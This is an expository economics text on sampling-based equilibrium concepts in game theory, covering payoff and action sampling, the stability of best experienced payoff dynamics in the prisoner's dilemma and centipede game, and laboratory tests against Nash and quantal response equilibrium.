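| 10 | 90% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

Making the loss a thousand times larger would not deter any player whose sample missed it. In a game, the loss might come from the one opponent in a hundred who cheats. A player who ran 100 real trials to find out about the loss would lose about 900 on average. Recalling other people's experiences would lose the player less, provided that those who suffered the large loss can still report it.

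In *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020) used this kind of neglect to predict when a tax on risky behaviour would backfire. Participants repeatedly chose among a safe option and two risky ones. The less dangerous risky option usually paid 2 minus a tax, but had a 3% chance of losing 20. The more dangerous one usually paid 1.5 and had a 6% chance of losing 20.

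With a tax of 0.4, the less dangerous option usually paid 1.6, slightly more than the other. With a tax of 0.8, it usually paid 1.2, so people who relied on a few past results would often switch to the more dangerous option. In simulations, the higher tax raised the accident rate from 1.7% to 2.8% when players used between one and nine past results, but lowered it from 0.8% to 0.6% when they used all of them. Among 85 real participants, the rate rose from 1.4% to 1.8%, as the small-sample model predicted, although the model that used all past results fitted their choices better overall. *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021) also reports a clear preference for the dangerous choice in one version of a repeated group game.

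### Sampling actions instead of payoffs

The driver who asks others which road they take follows a different procedure, which Osborne and Rubinstein (2003) introduced for large populations in *Sampling Equilibrium, with an Application to Strategic Voting*. Each player observes the actions of K other players, treats this sample as an accurate picture of the whole population, and chooses the best response. In an action-sampling equilibrium, the resulting choices have the same distribution as the actions players observe. Here K is the number of people observed, not the number of times a player tries each action.

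In the two-road game, a player who observes one other person responds to that person's action, so the equilibrium is 0.5, as it was for the player who imagined a single move by her opponent. A player who observes more people plays *a* if fewer than three-quarters of them do. If exactly three-quarters do, she is indifferent, and we can assume she picks at random.

| People observed | Equilibrium condition | Share of a |
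|---|---|---|
| 1 | p = 1 − p | 0.50 |
| 2 | p = 1 − p² | 0.62 |
| 3 | p = 1 − p³ | 0.68 |
| 4 | p = 1 − p⁴ − 2p³(1 − p) | 0.64 |

The fourth observation moves the population further from the Nash equilibrium at 0.75, so more information does not always bring play closer to it. Two observations give the same result as trying each road once, and four the same as trying each road twice. These matches are a coincidence of this game's payoffs and disappear when the bonus of 10 for meeting a driver on the narrow road is added. An action sampler ignores the bonus because it is the same on both roads, but a payoff sampler does not.

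Unlike a payoff sampler, an action sampler must know the payoff from each of her actions against anything her opponents might do, but she does not need to know their payoffs or work out how they think. Because she knows her own payoffs, she never chooses a strictly dominated action, since no sample could make it a best response. In the book exchange, where payoff samplers sometimes gave books away for nothing, action samplers would all keep their books.

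The player's mistake is to forget that a small sample may be unrepresentative. Osborne and Rubinstein apply this idea to elections. Nash equilibrium is not very helpful there because a voter who knows how everyone else will vote usually knows that her own vote cannot change the result, so almost any result can be an equilibrium.

In this model, each voter prefers the left, centre or right candidate and asks two other voters how they will vote. A left-wing voter switches to the centre if one plans to vote for the centre and the other for the right, because her vote then seems likely to decide between those two candidates. Right-wing voters do the equivalent, and centrists always vote for the centre.

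Suppose that 40% of voters support the left, 40% the right and 20% the centre. In equilibrium, about 24% of left-wing and right-wing voters switch to the centre, which wins with 39% of the vote. When the other two sides are equally strong, the centre candidate wins if more than one-seventh of voters support him. But if he has no supporters, he gets no votes, because nobody ever hears of a vote for him.

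### Drawing inferences from a sample

A player who gets the same answer from two people may not conclude that everyone would give it. In *Statistical Inference in Games*, Salant and Cherry (2020) let players use their samples in different ways to estimate how others act. A player might assume that the whole population acts in the same proportions as her sample, as in Osborne and Rubinstein's model, or she might combine the sample with her prior beliefs. The main requirement is that seeing more people take an action makes her expect more people to take it. She then chooses the best response to her estimate.

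Suppose commuters decide whether to drive to work. The benefit of driving is spread evenly across commuters from 0 to 1, and its cost is α⁴, where α is the share who drive. In the Nash equilibrium, everyone whose benefit exceeds the cost drives, so 1 − α = α⁴ and about 72% drive.

Now suppose each commuter asks one colleague and assumes everyone else does the same as that colleague. She drives if the colleague doesn't, because she expects empty roads, and stays off the road if the colleague does. The share who drive, α, must therefore equal 1 − α, so α = 0.5.

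If she asks two colleagues and only one of them drives, she expects a cost of (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, and drives if her benefit is higher. The equilibrium condition becomes

α = (1 − α)² + 2α(1 − α)(15/16), which gives α ≈ 0.60.

With three colleagues, the share is 0.64. If a commuter who sees one driver and one non-driver instead treats every value of α as equally likely, her expected cost is 1/5 rather than 1/16, because the cost is very high when α is near the top of its range. The equilibrium share with two colleagues then falls to 0.57.

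Salant and Cherry prove that games of this kind have exactly one equilibrium for each sample size and method of inference. If the cost of the action rises faster and faster as more people take it, and players' estimates are unbiased, fewer people take the action than in the Nash equilibrium. Overestimating the number of drivers by some amount raises the expected cost by more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Players whose estimates of traffic are right on average therefore overestimate the cost on average.

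If the cost rises linearly, as many people drive as in the Nash equilibrium, but they may be different people. When each commuter in the example above makes only one observation, her decision depends entirely on whom she asks, so people who gain a lot from driving are no more likely to drive than people who gain very little.

These models fix the sample size in advance. In Gonçalves's *Sequential Sampling and Equilibrium* (2020), players lose some utility each time they observe their opponents' actions, and they choose when to stop. The model can therefore predict how long people take to decide as well as what they choose. It is also closer to the standard model, because players have to weigh the utility they would lose by observing again against the value of the observation. Simon doubted that people know enough about such losses to do this.

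### Sampling with noisy choices

A player may also respond imperfectly to the information she gathers. *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) combines action sampling with logit, a standard model of noisy choice. After observing K opponents, a player estimates the payoff of each action and chooses each with a probability proportional to exp(estimated payoff/η). η measures the noise in her choices, and as it approaches zero she almost always chooses the action with the highest estimate. A sampling logit equilibrium is a distribution of actions that stays the same when players sample from it and follow this rule.

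Osawa finds that sampling errors systematically favour certain actions rather than just adding a second source of randomness to play. Suppose that *b*'s payoff is 1 lower than *a*'s, and η is 0.5. A player who knows this chooses *b* about 12% of the time. If her sample is instead equally likely to suggest a gap of 0 or a gap of 2, her estimate is right on average, but she chooses *b* 50% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second, an average of 26%. Underestimating the gap greatly increases her chance of choosing *b*, while overestimating it has little effect because that chance was already small.

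Osawa's main result describes these effects as changes to the payoffs. When samples are large, a sampling logit equilibrium is close to an ordinary logit equilibrium of a "virtual game", where players know how others behave and the payoffs have two adjustments. A variance premium favours actions whose estimated payoffs vary more than those of the alternatives. A curvature premium appears when payoffs do not change linearly with the number of people taking each action, for the same reason that commuters overestimated how bad traffic would be. In two-action games between randomly matched pairs, there is no curvature premium, and the variance premium favours the worse action.

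The approximation needs large samples when choices are precise. Osawa suggests that at η = 0.1 it becomes useful only with hundreds of observations, far more than the driver would collect from her neighbours.

Osawa also shows that when samples are small, the number of equilibria can depend on the sample size. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose the first of two technologies, 1 if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. Everyone choosing the first is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing the second. If players observe at most three others, there is only one sampling logit equilibrium, and the share of players choosing the first technology in it approaches 100% as the noise disappears. If they observe four or more, there are three such equilibria when the noise is small, including one in which almost everyone chooses the second.

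The difference depends on how a player responds to seeing a single user of the first technology. If she sees one among three people, she expects 2 × 1/3 from the first technology and 1 × 2/3 from the second, so they look equally good. If she sees one among four, she expects 1/2 from the first and 3/4 from the second, so the second looks better. Small samples favour the technology that does better against an opponent equally likely to choose either. In this game, that technology also pays more when everyone uses it, but that isn't true of every coordination game.

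## Where does a population of sampling players settle?

A distribution of play that reproduces itself is an equilibrium, but a population might never reach it, or might drift away after a small disturbance. The book exchange, for example, has one S(1)-equilibrium with giving and one without, and we can't tell from the definition of equilibrium which to expect.

Sethi approached this problem by working out how the population changes over time. In each short period, a small fraction h of the players revise their choices, or leave and make way for newcomers. Each of them tries every action K times and adopts the best. If α(a) is the share playing a at the start of the period, the share at the end is

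(1 − h)α(a) + h w(a, α, K).

The share has therefore changed by h times the difference between w(a, α, K) and α(a). Dividing by h and making the periods very short gives

dα(a)/dt = w(a, α, K) − α(a).

The average player revises once per unit of time. Economists call this process best experienced payoff dynamics. Sethi mainly studied K = 1, and later authors have used the same equation for larger K.

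In the two-road game with K = 1, the share p of drivers on the wide road changes at the rate 1 − p² − p. This rate is positive when p is below about 0.62 and negative when p is above it, so p moves to that value from any starting point. Drivers still change roads after that, but as many switch to the wide road as leave it.

An equilibrium is stable if a population that starts close to it stays close. It is asymptotically stable if the population also returns to it, and globally stable if the population reaches it from any starting point where every action is in use. It is unstable if arbitrarily small disturbances can lead the population away.

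Stability can depend on who meets whom. Suppose drivers from the north of town meet only drivers from the south, and let p and r be the shares of northerners and southerners on the wide road. Then p changes at the rate 1 − r² − p and r at the rate 1 − p² − r, so the gap p − r grows at the rate (p − r)(p + r − 1). It is still an equilibrium for both shares to be about 0.62, but p + r is then about 1.24, so any small gap widens. One group ends up on the wide road and the other on the narrow one, as in the pure Nash equilibria. Sethi shows that splitting a population in this way never makes an unstable equilibrium stable.

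### How a strict Nash equilibrium can be unstable

In most evolutionary models, actions with higher average payoffs spread. A strict Nash equilibrium is then always stable, because any other action does worse on average when nearly everyone plays the equilibrium action. Samplers do not compare true averages, and Sethi found that they can abandon a strict Nash equilibrium.

Suppose action a yields 3 against a and 1 against b, while action b yields 0 against a and 2 against b. Everyone playing b is a strict Nash equilibrium. Now let a small share ε of players switch to a. A player who tries each action once will usually meet b-players both times and choose b. But she will choose a if she meets an a-player in either trial, because she then gets 3 from a or 0 from b. Each trial has probability ε of meeting an a-player, so about 2ε of the revising players choose a. This is twice the share already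 playing it, so a spreads until everyone plays it.

The book exchange works similarly. When nobody gives, everyone gets 2. If a few people start giving one book, a newcomer who meets one of them gets 4 when she tries giving one book and 3 when she tries giving two. Either result would persuade her to give, so she has two chances to be persuaded, and giving spreads. Sethi started a simulation with 98% of people giving nothing, and it moved quickly to the equilibrium with giving, which is stable. The equilibrium without giving is unstable.

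Sethi's theorem for symmetric two-player games with K = 1 generalises this argument. A strict Nash equilibrium is unstable if a player whose opponent departs from it always has at least two non-equilibrium actions that would give her more than her equilibrium payoff. With three or more players, one such action is enough, because she meets at least two opponents in each trial and so has at least two chances of meeting one who has departed from the equilibrium.

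Many experiments on public goods meet this condition. Suppose three or more people can each contribute money to a common project, and every dollar contributed returns more than 50 cents but less than a dollar to each person. Contributing nothing is strictly dominant, yet a population of samplers will not settle on it. People do contribute in these experiments, but Sethi acknowledges that altruism would also explain this.

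### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two players can each cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each a payoff of 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. The gain from defecting against a cooperator is g, and the loss from cooperating against a defector is l, both positive. A player who tries each action once gets a higher payoff from cooperating only if they meet a cooperator when they cooperate and a defector when they defect.

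| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 1 | −l |
| She defects | 1 + g | 0 |

Let x be the share of players who cooperate. With K = 1, a player adopts cooperation only if she meets a cooperator while cooperating and a defector while defecting, which has probability x(1 − x). The share therefore changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x) − x = −x².

Cooperation dies out slowly. Its share falls from 50% to 10% after the average player has revised 8 times, and to 1% after 98 revisions.

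Now let K = 2, with g and l both below 1. A player's total from two trials depends on how many cooperators she meets.

| Cooperators met | Total from cooperating | Total from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2l | 0 |
| 1 | 1 − l | 1 + g |
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 2g |

If she meets two cooperators while cooperating, her total of 2 beats defection unless she also meets two cooperators while defecting. This happens with probability x²(1 − x²). If she meets one cooperator while cooperating, her total of 1 − l is positive, so it beats defection only if she meets no cooperators while defecting. This has probability 2x(1 − x) × (1 − x)². If she meets none, defection wins. Adding these up gives

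w = x²(1 − x²) + 2x(1 − x)³.

When x is small, w is close to 2x. If 1% of the population cooperates, for example, about 1.95% of revising players adopt cooperation. Everyone defecting is therefore unstable. Setting w equal to x and dividing by x gives

3x³ − 6x² + 5x − 1 = 0,

whose only real solution is x ≈ 0.28. The share of cooperators rises when it is below 28% and falls when it is above.

Each cooperator would still do better by defecting. If g and l are both 0.5, cooperators average −0.08 at this point and defectors average 0.42. But the average across the population is 0.28, compared with 0 if everyone defects.

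Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich prove a general version of this result in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*. If K is at least 2, and g and l are both below 1/(K − 1), the population has a single globally stable equilibrium, in which between 28% and 50% of players cooperate. The share rises with K but stays below 50%, because cooperation does better only if a player meets more cooperators while cooperating than while defecting. This happens less than half the time, since the reverse is just as likely and the numbers are sometimes equal.

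The limit on l comes from the case where cooperators are rare. A player who meets one cooperator in K trials of cooperation earns a total of 1 − (K − 1)l, compared with 0 from defecting against defectors. One meeting is therefore enough to make her choose cooperation if l is below 1/(K − 1), and she has K chances of such a meeting. If l is above this limit, she must meet at least two cooperators, which is too unlikely for cooperation to spread from a small base. With l = 0.4, cooperation can spread from a small base if K is 2 or 3, but not if K is 4 or more. g does not affect this condition because a player can almost never exploit a cooperator when nearly everyone defects.

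For K = 2 or 3, Arigapudi and colleagues also show that g has little effect on the final outcome. Between 24% and 33% of players cooperate if l is below the limit, and nobody does if it is above. They compare this with a 2018 review by Friederike Mengel of 29 laboratory sessions in which people played the game with strangers. On average, 37% cooperated, and cooperation fell as l rose but did not depend on g. Sampling explains that pattern better than theories in which people make errors or care about fairness, which mostly predict that a higher g reduces cooperation. It explains the level of cooperation less well, because the median l in these sessions was 1, so in at least half of them l was too high for players with K = 2 or 3 to cooperate.

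### Supporters and spoilers

Meeting a cooperator makes cooperation look better than it is. Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019), in *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, call an action with this effect a supporter. They call an action a spoiler if a rare encounter with it can make the equilibrium action look worse.

Suppose three people each decide whether to contribute to a project. Contributing costs 2 and brings 3 to everyone, including the contributor.

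| | Both others contribute | One other contributes | Neither contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| She contributes | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| She does not | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Contributing is strictly dominant, and everyone is best off when all three players contribute. But a sampler who meets one free-rider while contributing, and none while free-riding, gets 4 from contributing and 6 from free-riding, so she stops contributing. She has two chances of meeting a free-rider while contributing, so free-riding spreads. She chooses to free-ride whenever she meets more free-riders while contributing than while free-riding. This gives the same equation as the prisoner's dilemma with K = 2, and the population settles with 28% free-riding. Spoilers make contributing unstable, even though no combination of actions pays more than the 7 each player gets when all three contribute. Sethi overlooked this possibility in reasoning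 that a dominant action could be unstable only if some other combination paid a player more.

Small groups of players can also unsettle an equilibrium if they do well when they meet one another. Sandholm and colleagues give an example of price competition with three prices, where two sellers get 2 each if both charge the lowest price and 5 each if both charge the highest. With K = 1, sellers still end up at the lowest price. With K = 2, a seller who tries the highest price twice and meets one other high-price seller gets 5 from that trial and nothing from the other, compared with 4 from two trials of the lowest price. Either trial can produce such a meeting, so high prices spread, and the population settles on a mixture of prices.

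When K is at least 2 and the payoffs produce no ties, a fairly simple procedure checks for all these effects at once. It starts with a list of every action except the equilibrium action, then repeatedly deletes any action that would not benefit, through support or spoiling, from a rare encounter with one of the actions still on the list. The equilibrium is stable if this eventually deletes every action on the list. Arigapudi and colleagues proved the underlying condition, and Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2022), in *Stability of strict equilibria in best experienced payoff dynamics*, showed that checking it takes no more work than the usual repeated deletion of dominated strategies.

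As K grows, one unusual encounter has to outweigh more ordinary ones. Suppose two players each get a payoff of 5 if both use a new technology, 1 if both use an old one, and 0 otherwise. When almost everyone uses the old technology, K trials of it typically total K, while K trials of the new one total 5 if the player meets a single user of it. The population can escape the old technology if K is 2, 3 or 4, but not if K is above 5. Sandholm and colleagues prove that once K is large enough, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable and a strictly dominant action spreads to the whole population from any starting point.

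These results mostly assume that players try every action. If players compare only their current action with one other, an action that always pays 1 can survive alongside one that always pays 2. In Sandholm and colleagues' example, a third action pays 2 except against itself, when it pays 0. A player who compares this third action with the one that always pays 1 will choose the latter if the third pays 0. In equilibrium, about 5% of the population uses the action that always pays 1.

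### The centipede game

In the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, two players take turns to stop the game or continue. A player who continues does worse than by stopping if her opponent stops at the next move, but better if he continues too. In the two-move version that Osborne and Rubinstein discuss, the payoffs to players 1 and 2 are:

| What happens | Player 1 | Player 2 |
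|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 continues, player 2 stops | 0 | 3 |
| Both continue | 2 | 2 |

Player 2 prefers 3 to 2, so she would stop if she got the chance. Player 1 foresees this and stops at once. He also stops at once for certain in every Nash equilibrium, however long the game is.

Now suppose both players try each action once. Let p be the probability that player 1 stops and q the probability that player 2 does. Stopping always gives player 1 a payoff of 1, and continuing gives him 0 if player 2 stops and 2 otherwise. He therefore stops exactly when player 2 stopped in his trial of continuing, so p = q.

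If player 1 continues when player 2 tries stopping, she gets 3 and chooses to stop. If player 1 stops in both of her trials, she gets 0 each time and picks at random. Otherwise she gets 0 from stopping and 2 from continuing. So

q = (1 − p) + p²/2.

Since p = q, this gives p = 2 − √2, so each player stops with probability of about 0.59. Player 1 averages about 0.93, slightly less than the 1 he could have had by stopping, while player 2 averages 1.07 instead of 0.

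Osborne and Rubinstein point out a weakness in this explanation. When player 2 tries stopping and gets 0, player 1 has ended the game before her turn, but she still counts the 0 against stopping. If she counted only the trials in which she moved, she would compare 3 with 2 and always stop, and player 1 would learn to stop too. The model therefore makes sense here only if the players fail to understand the game's sequential structure.

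The figure of 0.59 also depends on how player 2 breaks ties. Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019), in *Best experienced payoff dynamics and cooperation in the centipede game*, show that if players break ties by stopping as early as possible, a population playing the two-move game ends up with everyone stopping.

The results are more robust in longer games. If each player has T turns, player 1 has T plans other than stopping at once. When he tries each plan, stopping at once does best only if player 2 stops at her first turn in every trial of the other T plans. The probability p that he stops at once is therefore qᵀ, where q is the probability that player 2 stops at her first turn. For p to stay well above zero as T grows, q would have to approach 1. But player 2 can learn that stopping pays only if player 1 continues, so q cannot be much higher than 1 − p. Osborne and Rubinstein conclude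 that p approaches zero as the game gets longer.

Sandholm and colleagues found that samplers abandon immediate stopping in any game of three or more moves with K = 1, even if they break ties by stopping early. In a four-move game, player 1 has two plans that involve continuing. If he tests either plan against one of the rare opponents who also continue, that plan beats stopping. He has two chances of being persuaded, as in the book exchange, and so does player 2. Continuing therefore spreads, and its payoff rises as more people continue.

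The population settles at a cooperative equilibrium, where most games end within the last few moves, however long the game is. Sandholm and colleagues solved the equations exactly for games of up to six moves and numerically for games of up to 20. They also checked a billion random starting points for each length from 4 to 20 moves, and the population was always moving closer to this equilibrium.

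Cooperation declines slowly as samples grow. In a four-move game where continuing lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises her opponent's by 3, 79% of first movers still continue when players try each plan 32 times (K = 32). About 7% of second movers plan to continue at both their turns, although stopping at the last one is never worse. Always continuing gives them an average payoff only 0.21 lower than stopping at the last turn, and chance often produces differences of 0.37 between averages of 32 trials. A second mover therefore has about a 28% chance of ranking these two plans wrongly.

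For some larger K, the population never settles. With K = 50, the share of first movers who continue keeps rising and falling between 50% and 83%. With K = 200, it moves between 16% and 45%. An equilibrium still exists, but it is unstable, so calculating only the equilibrium would miss the cycle. Stability also matters for the other sampling models. Osawa gives conditions on the payoffs under which an equilibrium is stable when players observe large samples of others' actions and respond with some noise.

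Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran the best-known laboratory test of the centipede game with American students in 1992. They used an exponential version, in which the two sums on offer started at 40 and 10 cents and doubled with each move. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) describes this as one of three types common in experiments. Samplers with K = 1 respond only to the order of the payoffs. That order is the same here as in Sandholm and colleagues' games, so the samplers' equilibria in those games also give predictions for this experiment.

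| Game ends at | Four moves, K = 1 | Four moves, students | Six moves, K = 1 | Six moves, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | 11% | 7% | 0% | 1% |
| Move 2 | 30% | 36% | 0% | 6% |
| Move 3 | 33% | 37% | 11% | 20% |
| Move 4 | 16% | 15% | 30% | 38% |
| Move 5 | – | – | 33% | 25% |
| Move 6 | – | – | 16% | 8% |
| Nobody stops | 9% | 5% | 9% | 1% |

The predictions for the four-move game are close for a model with no adjustable parameters, and far better than the Nash prediction that every game ends at move 1. In the six-move game, the students tended to stop earlier than samplers would.

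But the students knew the payoffs and the order of moves, so the model does not describe their situation. McKelvey and Palfrey explained the results by supposing that a few players are altruists who always continue, which gives selfish players a reason to continue for a while too. Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour in the Centipede Game*, also appeal to motives that a sampler lacks. The students' learning is a further problem for the sampling model, because they already stopped earlier than it predicts in the six-move game and stopped even earlier with experience.

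## Do sampling models predict laboratory play better than Nash equilibrium?

The centipede game is an awkward test of sampling, because players who care about each other may also keep the game going. A cleaner test uses games in which the players' interests conflict and the only Nash equilibrium is mixed. Sampling and Nash equilibrium then both predict how often people will choose each action, so experimenters can compare the predictions with actual play. *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008) made this comparison for Nash equilibrium, payoff sampling, action sampling and two other theories. Its ranking of the five theories contained mistakes, which other economists corrected three years later.

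### Twelve games in Bonn

Selten and Chmura recruited 864 students and divided them into 108 groups of eight. Each group played one of twelve games for 200 rounds. Four members always chose a row and four always chose a column, and each player faced a random opponent from the other side in each round. Everyone knew the full payoff table and saw the opponent's choice after each round. Playing 200 rounds gave behaviour time to settle, which matters because all five theories describe only where behaviour ends up.

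In six of the games, the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number, so the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. Twelve groups played each of these constant-sum games, and six groups played each of the others.

Each theory predicts two numbers per game: the share u of row players choosing "up" and the share l of column players choosing "left". If a group's actual shares are f and g, the theory's squared distance for that group is

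(f − u)² + (g − l)².

Selten and Chmura averaged this over the groups in each game and then over the twelve games. Lower scores are better. A theory that is wrong by 10 percentage points on both numbers scores 0.02.

In game 1, the payoffs always add up to 18. Rowena chooses the row and Colin the column, and her payoff comes first.

| | Colin plays left | Colin plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena plays up | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
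| Rowena plays down | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

Rowena does better playing up against left and down against right, while Colin does better playing right against up and left against down. In the Nash equilibrium, each player is indifferent between their two actions. Let l be the probability that Colin plays left and u the probability that Rowena plays up. Rowena is indifferent when 10l = 9l + 10(1 − l), so l = 10/11, or 0.909. Colin is indifferent when 8u + 9(1 − u) = 18u + 8(1 − u), so u = 1/11, or 0.091.

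The students in the row role played up 7.9% of the time, and those in the column role played left 69.0% of the time. Nash equilibrium is almost exactly right about the row players, but it predicts that column players choose left 91% of the time, which is 22 points too high. That frequency makes Rowena, the row player, indifferent between her actions, but Colin's own payoffs give him no reason to choose it.

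### One trial or six

If both players try each action once, the prediction is worse. When Rowena tries up, she gets 10 if Colin plays left and 0 otherwise. A 10 beats the 9 she gets from down if she meets left again, and ties with the 10 she gets if she meets right. So

u = l² + l(1 − l)/2.

Colin keeps right whenever he meets up while trying it, because nothing else pays 18. If he meets down instead, right pays 8, which loses to the 9 from left against down and ties with the 8 from left against up. So

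l = (1 − u)² + u(1 − u)/2.

The solution is u ≈ 0.38 and l ≈ 0.50. Its squared distance from the students' average behaviour is 0.125, compared with 0.048 for Nash equilibrium. Playing up risks losing 10 to gain 1, but a player who tries each action once notices only that 10 is more than 9, so she plays up far too often.

More trials correct this. With K = 6, Rowena's total from up is 60 if all six opponents play left. A single opponent who plays right reduces it to 50 or less, while down always brings at least 54. She therefore keeps up only after six lefts out of six. In the same way, Colin keeps left only if all six opponents he meets while trying right play down. Apart from very rare ties, the equilibrium conditions are

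u = l⁶ and l = (1 − u)⁶.

| | Share playing up | Share playing left |
|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| K = 2 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| K = 4 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| K = 6 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Observed | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Selten and Chmura tried every K from 1 to 10 and found that 6 fitted the twelve games best. The success of payoff sampling in this experiment therefore supports K = 6 but offers little support for the simpler model with one trial per action, which most of the later theory uses.

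### Noise and regret

A sampler's errors come from having too little information. In a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey proposed in 1995, players know the expected payoff of each action but respond to it with noise. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe it as replacing best responses with better responses, so that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the usual logit version, Rowena plays up with probability

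u = exp(λE(up)) / [exp(λE(up)) + exp(λE(down))],

where E is the expected payoff given how Colin actually plays, and λ measures how precisely she responds. It is the inverse of the noise η in Osawa's model. If λ is 0, she tosses a coin, and as λ grows she approaches a perfect maximiser. Colin responds in the same way, and in equilibrium each player's probabilities are correct responses, in this noisy sense, to the other's.

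In game 1, up pays Rowena 11l − 10 more than down on average, and left pays Colin 1 − 11u more than right. The two conditions become

u = 1/[1 + exp(λ(10 − 11l))] and l = 1/[1 + exp(λ(11u − 1))].

With λ = 1.05, the value that best fits all twelve games, u is 0.042 and l is 0.638.

Selten's own theory, impulse balance equilibrium, involves no maximisation. After each round, a player compares what she earned with what the other action would have earned her. If the other action would have earned more, she feels an impulse towards it equal to the extra payoff she missed. In equilibrium, her impulses in the two directions are equal on average.

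Selten also counts losses double, taking as the reference point the most a player can guarantee herself with a single action. Rowena can guarantee 9 by playing down. Halving everything above 9 turns her 10s into 9.5s, so that a loss below 9 weighs twice as much as a gain above it. She then regrets playing up against right by 9.5, and playing down against left by 0.5. Colin can guarantee 8, so his 18 becomes 13 and his 9 becomes 8.5. He regrets left against up by 5 and right against down by 0.5. The balance conditions are

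9.5 × u(1 − l) = 0.5 × (1 − u)l

5 × ul = 0.5 × (1 − u)(1 − l),

which give u = 0.068 and l = 0.580. Without the double counting, l would be 0.5. The theory has nothing to fit to the data, because Selten fixed the weight on losses in advance.

### The correction

In the 2008 paper, impulse balance came first, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, quantal response and Nash equilibrium. The difference between the first two was not significant, but the top three did much better than the bottom two. Selten and Chmura concluded that the newer theories clearly outperformed the established ones.

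Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games: Comment*, reanalysed the data and found errors in the calculations. After these were corrected, Nash equilibrium still fitted worst, but the other four theories fitted about equally well.

The errors worsened the results for quantal response most. Selten and Chmura had used λ = 8.84, at which players respond so precisely that they are nearly in Nash equilibrium. With this value, the model predicts that 88% of column players choose left in game 1, compared with 64% at the correct best fit, λ = 1.05. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) also uses 1.05. The best sample size for action sampling changed from 7 opponents to 12. Selten and Chmura had liked 7 because it is close to the number of items people can hold in short-term memory, a reason that does not apply to 12. The best K for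 payoff sampling remained 6.

*Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games* (Chmura, Goerg and Selten, 2012) gives corrected predictions for action sampling and impulse balance. Using these, and solving the other two theories at their corrected parameters, we can calculate how far each theory's predictions are from the average behaviour in each game.

| Theory | Fitted value | Average squared distance | Typical error per share |
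|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | none | 0.026 | 11.4 points |
| Quantal response | λ = 1.05 | 0.005 | 4.9 points |
| Payoff sampling | K = 6 | 0.004 | 4.5 points |
| Action sampling | 12 opponents | 0.004 | 4.3 points |
| Impulse balance | none | 0.004 | 4.2 points |

In *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games: Reply*, Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections but denied that the four theories were indistinguishable. They compared the theories' squared distances group by group, using a permutation test, which estimates how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise if the labels of the two theories were swapped at random.

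All four theories predicted play clearly better than Nash equilibrium, overall and in each type of game. Payoff sampling also did better than quantal response, at the 5% significance level overall and the 0.1% level in the constant-sum games. Action sampling did better than quantal response overall, but only at the 10% level, and impulse balance did so only in the non-constant-sum games. The two sampling theories and impulse balance did not differ significantly overall, although the sampling theories did better in the constant-sum games and impulse balance in the others.

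Selten and colleagues concluded that sampling clearly outperformed quantal response. That seems too strong, because their typical errors differ by about half a percentage point. All four alternatives outperform Nash equilibrium by more than ten times that margin.

The two sides also disagreed about loss aversion, which only impulse balance includes. Brunner and his coauthors reanalysed a game from a 2003 experiment in which impulse balance fit much better than the other theories. When they added loss aversion to quantal response and the two sampling theories, all three fit slightly better than impulse balance. Selten and colleagues replied that this result did not hold in their own twelve games, where adding loss aversion worsened the fit of Nash equilibrium and both sampling theories and made no overall difference to the fit of quantal response. So loss aversion cannot be the only reason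 impulse balance fits well, and adding it to the other theories does not generally improve them.

The public archive of Selten and Chmura's replication data still shows the original ranking without the correction. In August 2026, Osawa cited the 2008 comparison as evidence that sampling models often fit better than quantal response, but the corrected results support only a much weaker version of that claim.

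### A bonus that should not matter

Each constant-sum game in the experiment is paired with a modified version of itself. Game 7, for example, is game 1 with an extra 4 for Rowena whenever Colin plays right and an extra 4 for Colin whenever Rowena plays up.

| | Colin plays left | Colin plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena plays up | 10, 12 | 4, 22 |
| Rowena plays down | 9, 9 | 14, 8 |

Like the town's payment to drivers whose opponent takes the narrow road, the bonuses affect payoff samplers but not VNM-rational players or action samplers. They also cancel out of the quantal response formula. Nash equilibrium, action sampling and quantal response therefore each predict the same behaviour in both games, whatever their parameters, while payoff sampling predicts a change.

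| | Up, game 1 | Up, game 7 | Left, game 1 | Left, game 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.079 | 0.141 | 0.690 | 0.564 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| Quantal response | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.638 | 0.638 |
| Action sampling | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| Payoff sampling | 0.071 | 0.060 | 0.643 | 0.691 |
| Impulse balance | 0.068 | 0.104 | 0.580 | 0.634 |

The students' use of Left fell by almost 13 percentage points between the games, more than three times the standard error of the difference. This is evidence against the three theories that predict no change.

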